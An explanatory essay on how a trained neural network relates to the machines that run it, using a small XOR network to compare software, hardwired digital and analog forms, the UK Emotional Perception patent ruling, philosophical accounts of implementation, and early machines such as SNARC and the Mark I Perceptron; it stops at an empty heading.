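# Neural networks in software and in hardware: what each form allows an inspector to see and change

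## What is a trained neural network, apart from the machine that runs it?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the codes that stand for pieces of text. Its output is another list of numbers, such as a score for every word that might come next. Layers of simple units, loosely modelled on the neurons of a brain, turn the input into the output. Each unit does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the previous layer. The chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all use networks of this kind.

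Every connection between two units has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit affects the other. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and usually adds a constant called the bias. In a large network, these numbers come from training rather than being chosen by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as a process in which an algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the connection strengths when the output is wrong. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people often call them all "weights", according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024). Today's large models routinely have more than 100 billion parameters.

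The weights work only within an architecture, which specifies how many units the network has, which units connect to which, and what operation each one performs. Most leading general-purpose models use an architecture called the transformer. When the network processes an input, it computes a value for each unit, called the unit's activation. It computes new activations for each input using the same weights.

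A network's architecture and weights together determine which output it gives for each input, and neither specifies the machine that runs it. Misra and Saha (2010), in *Artificial neural networks in hardware*, a survey of two decades of chips, separate the specification of a network from its construction in hardware. The specification includes the pattern of connections, the number of layers and the rule each unit applies. An engineer who wants to build the network as hardware must also decide whether to make it analog or digital, how many bits of precision to use, where to store the weights, and whether the connections should be programmable or hardwired. Developers rely on the same separation when they release a model for download. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an "open-weight" model as one whose developer provides the complete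 weights, the tokenizer (the part that turns text into numbers), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. The release includes no hardware, and anyone with a large enough computer can use it.

In *microgpt.py*, Karpathy (2026) wrote a complete GPT-style language model, including its training, in plain Python with no supporting libraries. It has only 4,192 parameters, according to *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, a walk-through of the code. The model has also been ported to assembly language for the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990. In the file's heading, Karpathy describes it as the whole algorithm and adds that "everything else is just efficiency". That is a fair description of what a network computes, but much less so of what a person can do with one, because the machine determines whether anyone can see or change the numbers inside.

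### A network small enough to work by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1, with two hidden units and one output:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

y = 0.9·h1 + 1.1·h2 − 0.5

The answer is "yes" if y is above 0 and "no" otherwise. The weights are 1 and −1 into h1, −1 and 1 into h2, and 0.9 and 1.1 into the output, with a bias of −0.5. Working through the lines from input to output is the forward pass. For the input (1, 0), h1 is max(0, 1), which is 1, and h2 is max(0, −1), which is 0, so y = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. All four cases come out like this:

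| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | no |

The answer is "yes" when exactly one input is 1, a function called exclusive or, or XOR. The university course chapter *Breaking Through* explains that a network without a hidden layer cannot compute XOR, while one hidden layer is enough. To see why a hidden layer is needed, suppose a single unit with weights a and b and bias c could compute XOR. The two "yes" cases require a + c > 0 and b + c > 0, which add up to a + b + 2c > 0. The input (0, 0) requires c ≤ 0, so a + b + c is at least as large as a + b + 2c and is therefore also above 0. The unit would then output "yes" for (1, 1), where the correct answer is "no".

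The hidden layer is useful only because of the max(0, ·) rule, called the "rectified linear unit" or ReLU. According to *Deep Learning for Economists* (2024), rules of this sort let a network capture relationships that are not straight lines. Without the two max operations, the three formulas reduce to one, y = −0.2·x1 + 0.2·x2 − 0.5, which is below 0 for every input in the table.

The outputs 0.4 and 0.6 also carry more information than the two "yes" answers. A person writing XOR by hand would probably have used equal weights and got equal outputs. Many other sets of weights give the same four answers, so matching answers alone do not show that two networks are the same.

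### Gradients and rounding

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how much the result would change if that weight moved slightly. Suppose a trainer wants the output for (1, 0) to be 0.6 as well, and measures the error as the squared difference, (0.4 − 0.6)², or 0.04. The slope of that error with respect to y is 2 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.4. The slope of y with respect to the weight 0.9 is h1, which is 1. The product of these slopes is −0.4, so raising the weight reduces the error. A step of one tenth of that size raises the weight from 0.9 to 0.94 and, with everything else held still, y from 0.4 to 0.44. The weight 1.1 has a slope of zero because h2 is 0 for this input.

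Doing this by hand for a deep network would be hopeless. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the standard remedy, automatic differentiation, in which a program applies the rules of calculus to every operation in turn. In the usual form, laid out in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a forward pass stores the value at each node, and a backward pass then computes the slopes at those stored values. The method needs a machine that keeps the hidden values as well as the answer, because the slopes can depend on them. In the example, the slope for the weight 0.9 was the hidden value h1.

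Quantisation means storing numbers with fewer bits, which rounds them. Four bits allow only 16 possible values. If these run from −2 to 1.75 in steps of 0.25, then 0.9 and 1.1 both round to 1, while −0.5 stays the same. The network still computes XOR, but 0.4 and 0.6 have both become 0.5. Rounding to whole numbers is riskier. The bias of −0.5 is halfway between −1 and 0, and if it rounds to −1, y never rises above 0 and every answer is "no". Large models are still used with coarse rounding. For example, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B comes with 4-bit weights by default.

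### The same network as software

On an ordinary processor, the tiny network is a short program. The seven constants are stored in memory, each at an address. Instructions fetch x1 and x2, subtract, compare with zero and store the result as h1. They do the same for h2. Then they fetch 0.9 and 1.1, multiply, add and compare. To see h1, a programmer adds a line that prints it. To change 1.1 to 1.2, she writes the new number at the same address, and the next forward pass uses it.

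A programmable accelerator does the same job but performs more of the arithmetic at once. The two best-known kinds are the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics, and Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Such a chip treats the hidden layer's four weights as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplies it by a second matrix that holds all four inputs side by side. This one operation produces all eight hidden sums. The weights are still data that a program loads. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticize this arrangement in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* because current chips fetch a language model's weights again at every step of producing text, which they say takes most of the system's power.

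**A model on a GPU is a software implementation, however specialised the chip.** Groq and Cerebras accelerators keep the weights in memory on the chip itself, and Etched's Sohu has the transformer's flow of data built into its circuits, but all of them can still load a different set of weights. The usual vocabulary obscures this. *Neural network hardware*, a topic page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, groups GPUs, TPUs and analog arrays under a single heading, which is sensible for discussing which chips suit neural networks but doesn't show where a particular network's weights are.

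### The same network as a digital circuit

The network can also be built so that nothing needs loading. Multiplying the last formula by ten removes the fractions and makes the output 9·h1 + 11·h2 − 5. In binary, 9 is 8 + 1, and multiplying by 8 moves every digit three places to the left. A circuit can do that by connecting each wire of h1 to an adder input three positions higher. So 9·h1 takes two connections and one adder, and 11·h2, which is (8 + 2 + 1)·h2, takes three connections and two adders. The outputs are 4, 6 and −5, ten times the originals.

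The 9 exists in this circuit as a pattern of wires, not as the contents of a memory cell. Changing 11 to 12 would require different wiring, and therefore a new chip. (A designer can also store the weights in the cells of a read-only memory, but manufacturing still fixes them permanently.) While the circuit runs, the value of h1 exists as a voltage that stands for 0 or 1, but it has no address. Someone outside can read it only if the designer has laid a path to it.

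A designer might leave out h1 altogether. If the inputs are always 0 or 1 and only the yes-or-no answer matters, a single XOR gate can replace the whole network, and it has no weights or hidden units. Large models can't be simplified this drastically, but the example shows that a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without keeping its parts.

Hardwiring a network's weights can make its circuits smaller. Liu and colleagues' design, which has not been built, puts a language model's weights into the metal wiring, and they estimate that a circuit for multiplying by one fixed 4-bit number is about six times smaller than a general 4-bit multiplier. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (2026), another design study, estimates that programmable weights need 6.8 to 11 times as much logic as hardwired ones, plus storage, but let one chip run any model of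 the same architecture. A chip with hardwired weights can run only one model, which *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) sums up as "One Model, One Chip" and compares to old game cartridges. At least one company has gone past the design stage. *Physical Foundation Models*, by Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes a chip from the start-up Taalas with the language model Llama 3.1 8B hardwired into it.

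### The same network as an analog circuit

Digital circuits, hardwired or not, represent numbers as patterns of 0s and 1s, while analog circuits represent them directly as physical quantities such as voltage and current. By Ohm's law, the current through a component equals its conductance times the voltage across it, so a component whose conductance stands for a weight multiplies the voltage by that weight. Currents that flow into a shared wire add up. *Learning Dynamics in Memristor-Based Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) uses these two facts to carry out a neural network's multiplications and additions. The usual layout is a crossbar, a grid with inputs on the rows and sums on the columns.

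For the tiny network, let 0.1 volt stand for the value 1 and 100 microsiemens (a unit of conductance) for the weight 1. If h1 is 1, its 0.1 volt across a 90-microsiemens component drives a current of 9 microamps. For h2, the component is 110 microsiemens and the current is 11 microamps. The bias is negative, which a single conductance cannot represent. The common solution, which *Low-Rank-Based Approximate Computation with Memristors* (2025) also uses, is to send positive and negative weights to separate places and subtract one current from the other. Here, a constant 0.1 volt across 50 microsiemens on the negative side subtracts 5 microamps, leaving 4 if only h1 is 1, 6 if only h2 is 1, and −5 if both are 0. The two −1 weights in the hidden layer need the same treatment. An amplifier then turns each hidden layer current back into a voltage, and another circuit holds that voltage at zero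 if it would be negative.

This version never fetches a weight, and a large crossbar performs all its multiplications at once, but the results are less exact. Each memory cell is noisy and stores only a few distinct levels, so one cell cannot hold a weight precisely, as Aktukmak and Roberts (2026) explain in *Closed-Form Optimal Weight Splitting for Matrix-Vector Multiply on Noisy In-Memory Accelerators*. Engineers commonly split a weight across several cells, like the digits of a number. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) lists three errors: the conductance misses its target during programming, fluctuates from one use to the next, and drifts over time. If the 90 comes out as 88, the output for (1, 0) is 0.38, which still means "yes", but the weights on the device now differ slightly from those on file.

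Whether analog weights can be changed depends on the hardware. Crossbars of resistive memory can be given new values, within the limits above. Wright and colleagues propose fixing everything at manufacture, for example in a block of glass whose fine structure bends light in the pattern the network requires. Nobody has built such a device at the scale of a language model, and Wright and colleagues expect devices made to the same design to differ slightly.

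The table compares the four forms. In the last column, "exact copy" means a copy whose weights match the original's bit for bit.

| Form | Where do the weights sit? | Can anyone rewrite them? | Do activations exist as addressable numbers? | Can anyone make an exact copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program on a processor | In memory, as data | Yes, at any time | Yes | Yes, by copying a file |
| Program on a programmable accelerator | In memory on the chip or beside it, as data | Yes, by loading new ones | Yes, for as long as the program keeps them | Yes, by copying a file |
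| Hardwired digital circuit | In the wiring, or in read-only memory | No; new weights need a new chip | Only where the designer built a way to reach them; elsewhere they are bits on wires | Yes, by making another working chip from the same design |
| Analog circuit | In physical quantities such as conductances | In some devices, approximately; in others, no | No; they are voltages, currents or light, and someone has to measure them | No; a second device matches only approximately |

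## Is a neural network software, hardware or neither?

The seven numbers of the tiny network can be data in memory, a pattern of wires or a set of conductances. An obvious conclusion is that the network is an abstract function that any suitable machine can compute, rather than any of these forms. The UK Supreme Court came close to this view in February 2026, in a case about whether Emotional Perception AI could patent a system that uses a neural network to recommend music, videos and texts. According to the court's *Press Summary of Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), the judges endorsed a patent official's description of a network as "an abstract model". They reasoned that a network is not a type of hardware because many types of hardware can run it.

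In mathematics, though, a function only pairs inputs with outputs, which isn't enough to identify a network. If it were, the tiny network and the single XOR gate that can replace it would be the same network. So the abstract network has to include the steps between input and output. The court seems to have meant the network in this sense. According to IPPT's *UK Supreme Court, 11 February 2026* (2026), an editor's digest of the judgment, what matters is the arrangement of the neurons, each with its links, weights, bias and activation function (such as the max rule).

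A neural network considered as an abstract arrangement has no location. Nobody can overwrite a number in it or switch it off, so an inspector always works on a physical copy. The network's formulas describe exact arithmetic, but real machines round, which is one reason the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

### The network as a program

Like neural networks, programs are abstract but have physical copies. In his November 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, Karpathy argued that neural networks are a new kind of software. He described ordinary programming as writing explicit instructions in a language such as Python or C++. In a neural network, the weights replace those instructions, and no person writes them because there are far too many.

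*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) makes the comparison more exact. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a network's insides, how it does what it does. Olah likens this to reverse engineering a compiled binary, the file of machine code a computer produces by translating what a programmer wrote. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, and the activations to the program's memory. In the tiny network, the seven constants are the binary, the architecture with its two hidden units is the machine, and h1 is a place in memory.

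The comparison explains why weights are hard to read by themselves. A line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for, and Olah thinks the same is true of a weight. The 0.9 in the tiny network makes sense only to someone who knows that h1 is above zero when x1 is on and x2 is off. Olah therefore sees the central task as splitting the activations into parts that can be understood separately. These parts often match single units, because a rule like max(0, ·) acts on each unit separately. Programmers have a similar reason to keep one thing in each byte when a processor works on bytes. But many units, which Olah calls "polysemantic", can't be understood one at a time.

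Neural networks differ from compiled software in how they are made. Developers ordinarily write source code and then compile it. In the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah points out that training goes directly from an objective to the weights, and that "there was never anything like source code in the middle". Someone who takes apart an ordinary binary is looking for variables that a programmer once named, but a network may have no list of named variables to recover.

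A more basic objection is that weights are not instructions. A processor follows separate instructions to fetch a weight, such as 0.9, and multiply by it, while a hardwired circuit uses the weight without fetching it. Emotional Perception based its case on this objection. According to NIPC Law's *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller in the Supreme Court* (2026), the company argued that a network built as a physical device has no central processor and no sequence of instructions, so it neither is nor contains a program for a computer. It also argued that the same must be true of a network emulated on an ordinary computer, because that network works the same way.

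In 2023 the High Court accepted that a hardware network contains no program, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Examination of patent applications involving artificial neural networks (ANN)*. The Court of Appeal overturned this in 2024. According to later guidance from the same office, that court considered a network to be a computer and its weights and biases to be the program, in both hardware and software. The Supreme Court instead held that the physical machine is the computer and the whole network, including its architecture, is the program. By IPPT's account, this applies even to a trained network whose weights are fixed in a circuit that a factory can reproduce.

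Olah's comparison is closer to the Court of Appeal's version, since it treats the architecture as part of the machine. There may be no fact that settles whether the architecture belongs to the program or the machine, because it is part of the programmer's code when a network runs on a GPU and part of the machine when someone builds the network as a circuit.

Both sides in the case treated the hardware and software versions as equivalent, but that could mean either that both involve a program or that neither does. A broad definition of a computer decided the question. Corcoran (2026), in *UK Assessment of Computer Implemented Inventions moves closer to EPO Practice*, explains that the judges didn't want to tie European patent law to one technology, so they allowed a computer to be digital, analogue or quantum. They still wanted to exclude ovens, smoke detectors and old jukeboxes, which process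 information in a loose sense but don't compute.

That is a reasonable way to read a treaty, but it's weak evidence about anything else, because a patent examiner doesn't need to know whether anyone can read h1 out of a chip. The company didn't even lose its application, because the court held that a claim involving any hardware can count as an invention and sent the case back to the patent office for the remaining tests. CIPA's *Committee Updates* (2026), from the professional body for UK patent attorneys, reports that the office has since issued a practice notice for examiners.

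It still seems odd to describe weights both as data that a program loads and as a program. Both descriptions can hold if, as the philosopher Suber argues in *What is Software?* (1988), software and data are roles that the same pattern can play at different times. A key acts as software when it opens a lock and as data when a locksmith copies it. Weights are data to the person who copies or rounds the file. During a forward pass they act as software, the role Olah has in mind, because they determine how one set of activations becomes the next.

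### Soft for whom?

In "Three Myths of Computer Science" (1978), the philosopher James Moor argued that, for a given person and computer, software is the programs whose instructions that person can change, and hardware is the rest. He rejected the common view that software is abstract and hardware is physical. His objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, was that programs can be physical devices too.

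By Moor's test, a model is software to anyone who can change it and hardware to everyone else. If a language model's weights are in a chip's wiring, the model is software to the engineer still laying out the chip, who can change any weight, but hardware to the customer who buys the finished chip. A chatbot that runs on a company's GPUs is also hardware to its users, who can't change its weights, even though the company can load new ones whenever it likes. This result is strange but useful, because it makes us ask why someone can't change a model. The chatbot's users only lack permission, while the chip's owner couldn't change the weights even with permission because of how the factory made the chip.

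"Change" here must mean change between runs. The encyclopedia entry *Hardware and Software* observes that a program normally stays the same during execution, while the machine's state changes. Between runs, the program is easier to alter than the hardware. Trained weights on a GPU fit this pattern.

Suber distinguishes two meanings of "soft" that people tend to confuse. A pattern is alterable if someone can edit it in place. It is liftable if someone can move it to a different material, as when a program goes from a magnetic disk to punched cards. Firmware, a program built into a computer's circuits, is hard to alter, but Suber counts it as software because it is liftable. Similarly, nobody can edit a hardwired network's weights on the chip, but anyone who has the original file can run the same weights on a GPU.

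An engineer can adjust the conductances in a crossbar of resistive memory, but reading their exact values is hard. Suber holds that a digital pattern can reproduce an analog one to any desired accuracy. That is mathematically sound, but in practice someone must first measure the conductances, which are noisy and drift.

The best short answer is "neither", because the network itself is an abstract arrangement of operations and numbers. Every copy of it is physical, and calling a copy software or hardware describes how easily particular people can change or extract it.

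### What makes a device run a network?

All of this assumes there is a fact about which network a device runs. On the usual account, a device implements a computation if its physical states correspond to the computation's states and it moves from one physical state to the next whenever the computation moves between the corresponding states.

Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that almost anything meets this condition. When the tiny network runs on the input (1, 0), it goes through three stages: the inputs, the hidden values (1, 0) and the output 0.4. A rock warming in the sun has one temperature at noon, a slightly higher one a minute later and a higher one again a minute after that. If the first temperature stands for the inputs, the second for the hidden values and the third for the output, then the rock has gone through the right states in the right order, so on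 the usual account it ran the network. John Searle similarly objected that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them must match the structure of WordStar, a word processor.

Suber argues that even the commas in the first edition of Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* could serve as a program, given a suitable language and machine. This conclusion is milder than Putnam's because someone would have to build the machine first, whereas in Putnam's argument a rock computes without anyone building anything.

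In "Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?" (1996), David Chalmers replied to Putnam, arguing that the match between physical and computational states must also hold for inputs that nobody gave. If the input had been (0, 1), the hidden values would have been (0, 1) and the output 0.6. The rock, whose labels were fitted to one run, would have warmed up exactly as before because it has nowhere to receive an input.

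Chalmers also saw that this condition alone is too weak. A device with little more than a clock and a dial for recording the input can meet it if someone labels enough of the device's states. So Chalmers added the condition that if the computation's state has several parts, each must correspond to its own part of the device. A network's state has one such part for every unit. The XOR gate passes the test for the function XOR because it gives the right answer for every input, but it fails the test for the tiny network because no part of the gate takes the values of h1 and h2.

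These conditions rule out the rock, but they sometimes allow more than one mapping. Suppose an inspector probes the analog circuit and measures 0.1 volt at the point carrying h1. This is an activation of 1 only because the designer let 0.1 volt stand for 1. If she assumed that 0.2 volt stood for 1, she would read the same voltage as an activation of 0.5. She could then double her reading of the next weight, and every output would still be right. She could not discover which scale the designer used, however many new inputs she tested.

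**To read a network out of a device, an inspector must know how physical states map to weights and activations.** For a program in memory, the mapping is ordinary documentation of which address holds which value and in what number format. For a hardwired digital chip, she must know which wires carry which bits of which unit at each clock tick, because a designer may send several units' values through the same circuit in turn. For an analog device, she needs the scale, the pairs of currents that the circuit subtracts, and an estimate of how far the components have drifted. Someone without the mapping can try to infer it from measurements, but Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording found it hard to work out how even a simple microprocessor works with the methods neuroscientists use on brains.

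Some disagreements about what a network is go away when people say which level they are describing. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in *Vision* (1982). The computational level is what a system computes and why. The algorithmic level is how it does so, including how it represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level is the physical machinery. For the tiny network, the computational level is XOR, the algorithmic level is the two differences with their cut-offs and weights, and the implementation level is the memory cells, wires or conductances. People who call the network a function are describing the computational level, and people who call it a program are mostly describing the algorithmic one.

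*Using the Tools of Cognitive Science to Understand Large Language Models at Different Levels of Analysis* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies Marr's scheme to language models and suggests methods that suit each level. The lowest level in the scheme is the physical machinery, which in a brain is the neurons. The units of an artificial network look like neurons, but on a GPU they are numbers, and the physical machinery is the transistors that hold them. An explanation that stops at weights and units therefore leaves out the lowest level. This usually matters little for a GPU, but in an analog device errors in the components change the numbers themselves, so the explanation has to include the components.

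### Four senses of "the same network"

Suber also asks when two different patterns of bits are the same program. People readily say that two disks hold the same program when one holds a version for another computer, or a copy with the programmer's comments removed. According to Suber, people in these cases are judging by what the program does and what it is for. People switch standards in much the same way when they talk about "the same network", which can mean at least four things.

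The strictest standard for calling two networks the same is **the same bits**, which means their stored weights match digit for digit. This is the right standard for checking a downloaded file, but it can be stricter than necessary, because storing −0.5 in 16 bits rather than 32 changes the bits without changing the number.

A looser standard is **the same weights within a tolerance**, which is the only kind of weight match an analog device can offer. But one tolerance won't suit every weight. Raising the 0.9 in the tiny network by 0.5 leaves all four answers correct, while lowering the bias by 0.5, to −1, changes y for the input (1, 0) to −0.1, which is the wrong answer.

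**The same input-output behaviour** means the same output for every possible input. Anyone can check this for the tiny network, which has four inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces of text has about 10^47 possible prompts of ten pieces, so testers can only try a sample of them. Olah's case for looking inside networks starts from this problem. The number of possible inputs grows exponentially with input size, but the weights are a finite description of what the network does with all of them.

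Finally, two networks can go through **the same internal steps**, with matching activations at each stage. The tiny network shows how this can fail when behaviour matches perfectly. Double both weights into h1, and halve the weight out of it from 0.9 to 0.45:

h1 = max(0, 2·x1 − 2·x2)

y = 0.45·h1 + 1.1·h2 − 0.5

For the input (1, 0), h1 is now 2 instead of 1, and y is 0.45 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.4, as before. The output is also unchanged for every other input, including fractions and negative numbers, because doubling a number before cutting it off at zero gives the same result as doubling it afterwards. Any positive factor would work in place of 2, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

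The table compares four possible copies with the original, using a tolerance of 0.05 for the weights.

| Copy | Same bits? | Weights within 0.05? | Same behaviour? | Same internal steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file, copied to a similar computer | Yes | Yes | Yes, apart from possible rounding differences | Yes, with the same exception |
| Analog circuit with 0.88 in place of 0.9 | No | Yes | Same answers, but y is 0.38 instead of 0.4 for (1, 0) | Yes, if the hidden layer is accurate |
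| Rescaled network | No | No | Yes | Only after halving h1 |
| Single XOR gate | It has no weights | It has no weights | Same answers, but no value of y | No |

The difference in h1 matters to anyone who relies on its value, even though halving it restores the match. Suppose a safety monitor for the original network raises an alarm whenever h1 goes above 1.5. The alarm never goes off when each input is 0 or 1. If the same monitor is attached to the rescaled network, the alarm goes off every time the input is (1, 0), although the network behaves exactly as before.

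Further changes can also make the two networks behave differently. In the original network, the earlier training step raised the weight 0.9 to 0.94 and moved y from 0.4 to 0.44. The slope for that weight depends on h1, so in the rescaled network it is −0.8 instead of −0.4. The same rule therefore raises 0.45 to 0.53, and y rises to 0.56. Rounding also affects the networks differently. When weights are rounded to the 16 values from −2 to 1.75, the original network gives 0.5 for the input (1, 0). The rescaled one gives 0.375, because the weight 2 is out of range and becomes 1.75, while 0.45 becomes 0.5. Both networks still give all four correct answers, but a test that found them identical before rounding would no longer do so.

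## Why were early networks built as machines, and why did software replace them?

The first artificial neural networks existed only on paper. In "A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity" (1943), the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent. A neuron fires when enough of its excitatory inputs are on and none of its inhibitory inputs are. The hidden units of the XOR network fit this scheme. For example, h1 takes an excitatory connection from x1 and an inhibitory one from x2, so it fires only for the input (1, 0). Such a network doesn't learn, because its designer fixes every connection.

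According to the historian Tara Abraham, scholars have credited the paper with shaping both the digital computer and artificial intelligence. John von Neumann borrowed its notation in 1945 for his report on the EDVAC, an early design for a computer that keeps its program in memory. Nearly all neural networks eventually ran on computers of that kind, but the first people who wanted a network that learned built separate machines for it.

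### Knobs and motors

Marvin Minsky, later one of the founders of artificial intelligence, designed a randomly wired network that could learn from rewards while he was a student. In *Building my randomly wired neural network machine*, a 2011 interview, he recalled that "little motors and potentiometers" would change its simulated synapses. A potentiometer is an adjustable resistor, like a volume knob. Minsky and Dean Edmonds, a physics student, built the machine at Harvard in the summer of 1951 with a few thousand dollars of military research money. They called it SNARC, for Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Computer.

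SNARC had 40 neurons on racks, joined through a plugboard, and was about the size of a grand piano, according to Akst in *Machine, Learning, 1951*. Each neuron had a potentiometer whose knob set the probability that an incoming signal would produce an outgoing one, and the positions of these 40 knobs held everything SNARC learned. A moving light represented a rat looking for its way through a maze. When the rat made a correct choice, electric clutches turned the knobs to make the machine more likely to repeat that choice.

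Minsky could in principle have written a program instead. In 1981 he said he had found the computers of the time dauntingly complex and too small for any interesting learning. One he knew at Harvard had about a hundred memory registers, and even von Neumann's new machine, still unfinished that summer, had only a thousand. SNARC's forty weights would have fit in a thousand registers, so his point about size applies better to the networks he hoped to build later than to SNARC.

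SNARC had about 300 vacuum tubes and thousands of soldered connections, and something in it was usually broken. It worked anyway because its wiring was random, so losing one neuron made little difference. Minsky doubted that he and Edmonds ever found all the faults. The machine was later lent to students at Dartmouth College, who took it apart. One neuron survives, but the machine's learned settings were lost.

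### The perceptron ran on a computer first

Within a few years computers were large enough to simulate networks of neurons. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, Rochester, Holland and colleagues (1956) used an IBM 704 scientific computer to test the psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons organise themselves into groups called cell assemblies. Groups formed in the simulation, but they didn't behave quite as the theory required, so Rochester and colleagues proposed changing both the theory and the program.

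The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt took the same route with the perceptron, his family of trainable networks. His project at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory won the support of the Office of Naval Research in July 1957, he reported in the laboratory's magazine. The laboratory had been simulating perceptrons on a 704 since 1957, according to the abstract of his 1960 paper "Perceptron Simulation Experiments", which Alex reproduces in the reading notes *Rosenblatt*. Even the perceptron's first public demonstration, in Washington on 7 July 1958, was a simulation on a 704, according to Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network*.

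The perceptron, the best-known neural machine of its time, began as a program and became a machine later. In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) treated it as a theoretical model of the brain that could be built as an aid to study but did not have to be. He complained that the name had "an unfortunate tendency to suggest a specific piece of hardware".

*Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) describes that piece of hardware, the Mark I, part by part. A camera held a 20-by-20 grid of photoresistors, whose resistance depends on the light falling on them. Each of the 400 photoresistors drove a relay, an electrically operated switch, which put out a fixed voltage when the light was bright enough. Wires carried these signals to 512 association units. Each unit added up its inputs, some positive and some negative, and switched on if the total passed a threshold.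 Eight response units then added up the signals from the association units and output 1 or 0.

Training changed only the strength of each association unit's output. A potentiometer set that output anywhere between −11 and +11 volts, and a small motor turned the potentiometer's shaft. The positions of the 512 shafts were the trained weights. The operator showed the machine a picture and flipped a switch for each response unit that was wrong. This sent a voltage back to the motors of the association units that were on. She checked the answer every few seconds and opened the switch once it was right. At full voltage a shaft moved only about a sixteenth of a turn per minute, but the response units could react to a change of a few thousandths of a volt, so a slight turn was sometimes enough.

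Erasing the Mark I's weights took more than 20 minutes, while a program can set 512 numbers to zero almost instantly. The motors stopped below a certain voltage, so if the weights were only left to decay towards zero, each would keep a small remainder with the sign it had learned. The operator therefore had to drive every weight negative, let them all decay, and then let another circuit bring their average to zero.

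Training could not change the wiring between the photoresistors and the association units. Rosenblatt's team wanted this wiring to be random, so they wrote a program for the 704 to generate it. The operator supplied the number of units, the number of connections and a starting random number, and the computer printed a plan with one page for each of the full machine's 512 association units. Hay and colleagues call rewiring "a costly time-consuming job" that wore out the sockets. They advised using the next sockets if earlier mistakes had filled the planned ones, since random errors would not bias the machine. This was sensible for an experiment with random wiring, but it meant that the actual network could differ from the printed plan.

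The Mark I was little faster than a simulation of the same size. The wiring program allowed each association unit at most 15 positive and 15 negative connections, for a maximum of 15,360 across all units. Judging by its rated speed, the 704 would have needed roughly a second to process them one at a time. The Mark I computed the sums in parallel, but its motors limited how fast it could be trained.

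In 1962 Rosenblatt compared simulating networks with building them. Simulation was always more versatile, he wrote, because a researcher could make radical changes to a network's design. Its main drawbacks were that computers were too slow and had too little fast memory, and that a realistic environment was difficult to program. He expected that building some highly parallel networks might eventually be cheaper than simulating them, and he favoured a physical machine for recognising speech because taking in live sound would be more convenient than using digitised samples. But he called the Mark I's motors and plugboards "intolerable solutions for very large systems".

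The speech machine, Tobermory, had 12,000 weights in its last layer, according to Nagy's *Frank Rosenblatt, my distinguished advisor* (2011). Nagy, who was Rosenblatt's student, recalls that most of the Navy's money went into building machines, while most of the significant results came from simulations on large general-purpose computers. This is one participant's judgement half a century later, but it fits Rosenblatt's own plans, since he assigned most of the open problems on his 1962 list to simulation or mathematics.

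### ADALINE and the cheap weight

A large machine needed a cheap component that could add up many small corrections and hold the total. Rosenblatt reported that groups elsewhere were trying magnetic devices, and one at Cornell an electrochemical one. At Stanford, Bernard Widrow and his student Ted Hoff already had a different electrochemical device for ADALINE, their "adaptive linear neuron" of 1960. ADALINE was a single unit that answered yes or no according to the sign of its weighted sum. In the first version, a person turned the knobs. The rule for turning them was

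change in weight = step size × error × input

where the error is the desired sum minus the actual sum. Apart from a constant factor, this is the gradient step from the tiny network, in which an error of 0.2 and a hidden value of 1 raised the weight 0.9 to 0.94.

Widrow replaced the knobs with the memistor, a pencil lead in a copper-plating bath. Current in one direction deposited copper on the lead and lowered its resistance, and current in the other direction removed the copper. The lead kept its coating when the current stopped, so its resistance could serve as a weight. (The similarly named memristor, used in today's resistive crossbars, is a different device.) Widrow founded a company to sell memistors, but Hoff's later work at Intel mattered more. He helped design the 4004, released in 1971 as the first commercial microprocessor.

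Neither ADALINE nor the Mark I could train its hidden connections. In *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, Nils Nilsson, who worked on neural networks in the 1960s, tells Discover that the field lost favour mainly because nobody knew how to train a network with several layers. Rosenblatt had listed this as an unsolved problem. The solution that spread in the 1980s was backpropagation, which computes a slope for every weight in a backward pass and needs units whose output changes smoothly. The Mark I's association units were relays, whose output jumps from off to on and is flat everywhere else, so their slopes are zero and backpropagation cannot use those slopes to adjust the weights. A programmer simulating the same network could replace the jump with a smooth curve in a few lines of code, but changing the Mark I would have required new circuits.

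### The neurochips

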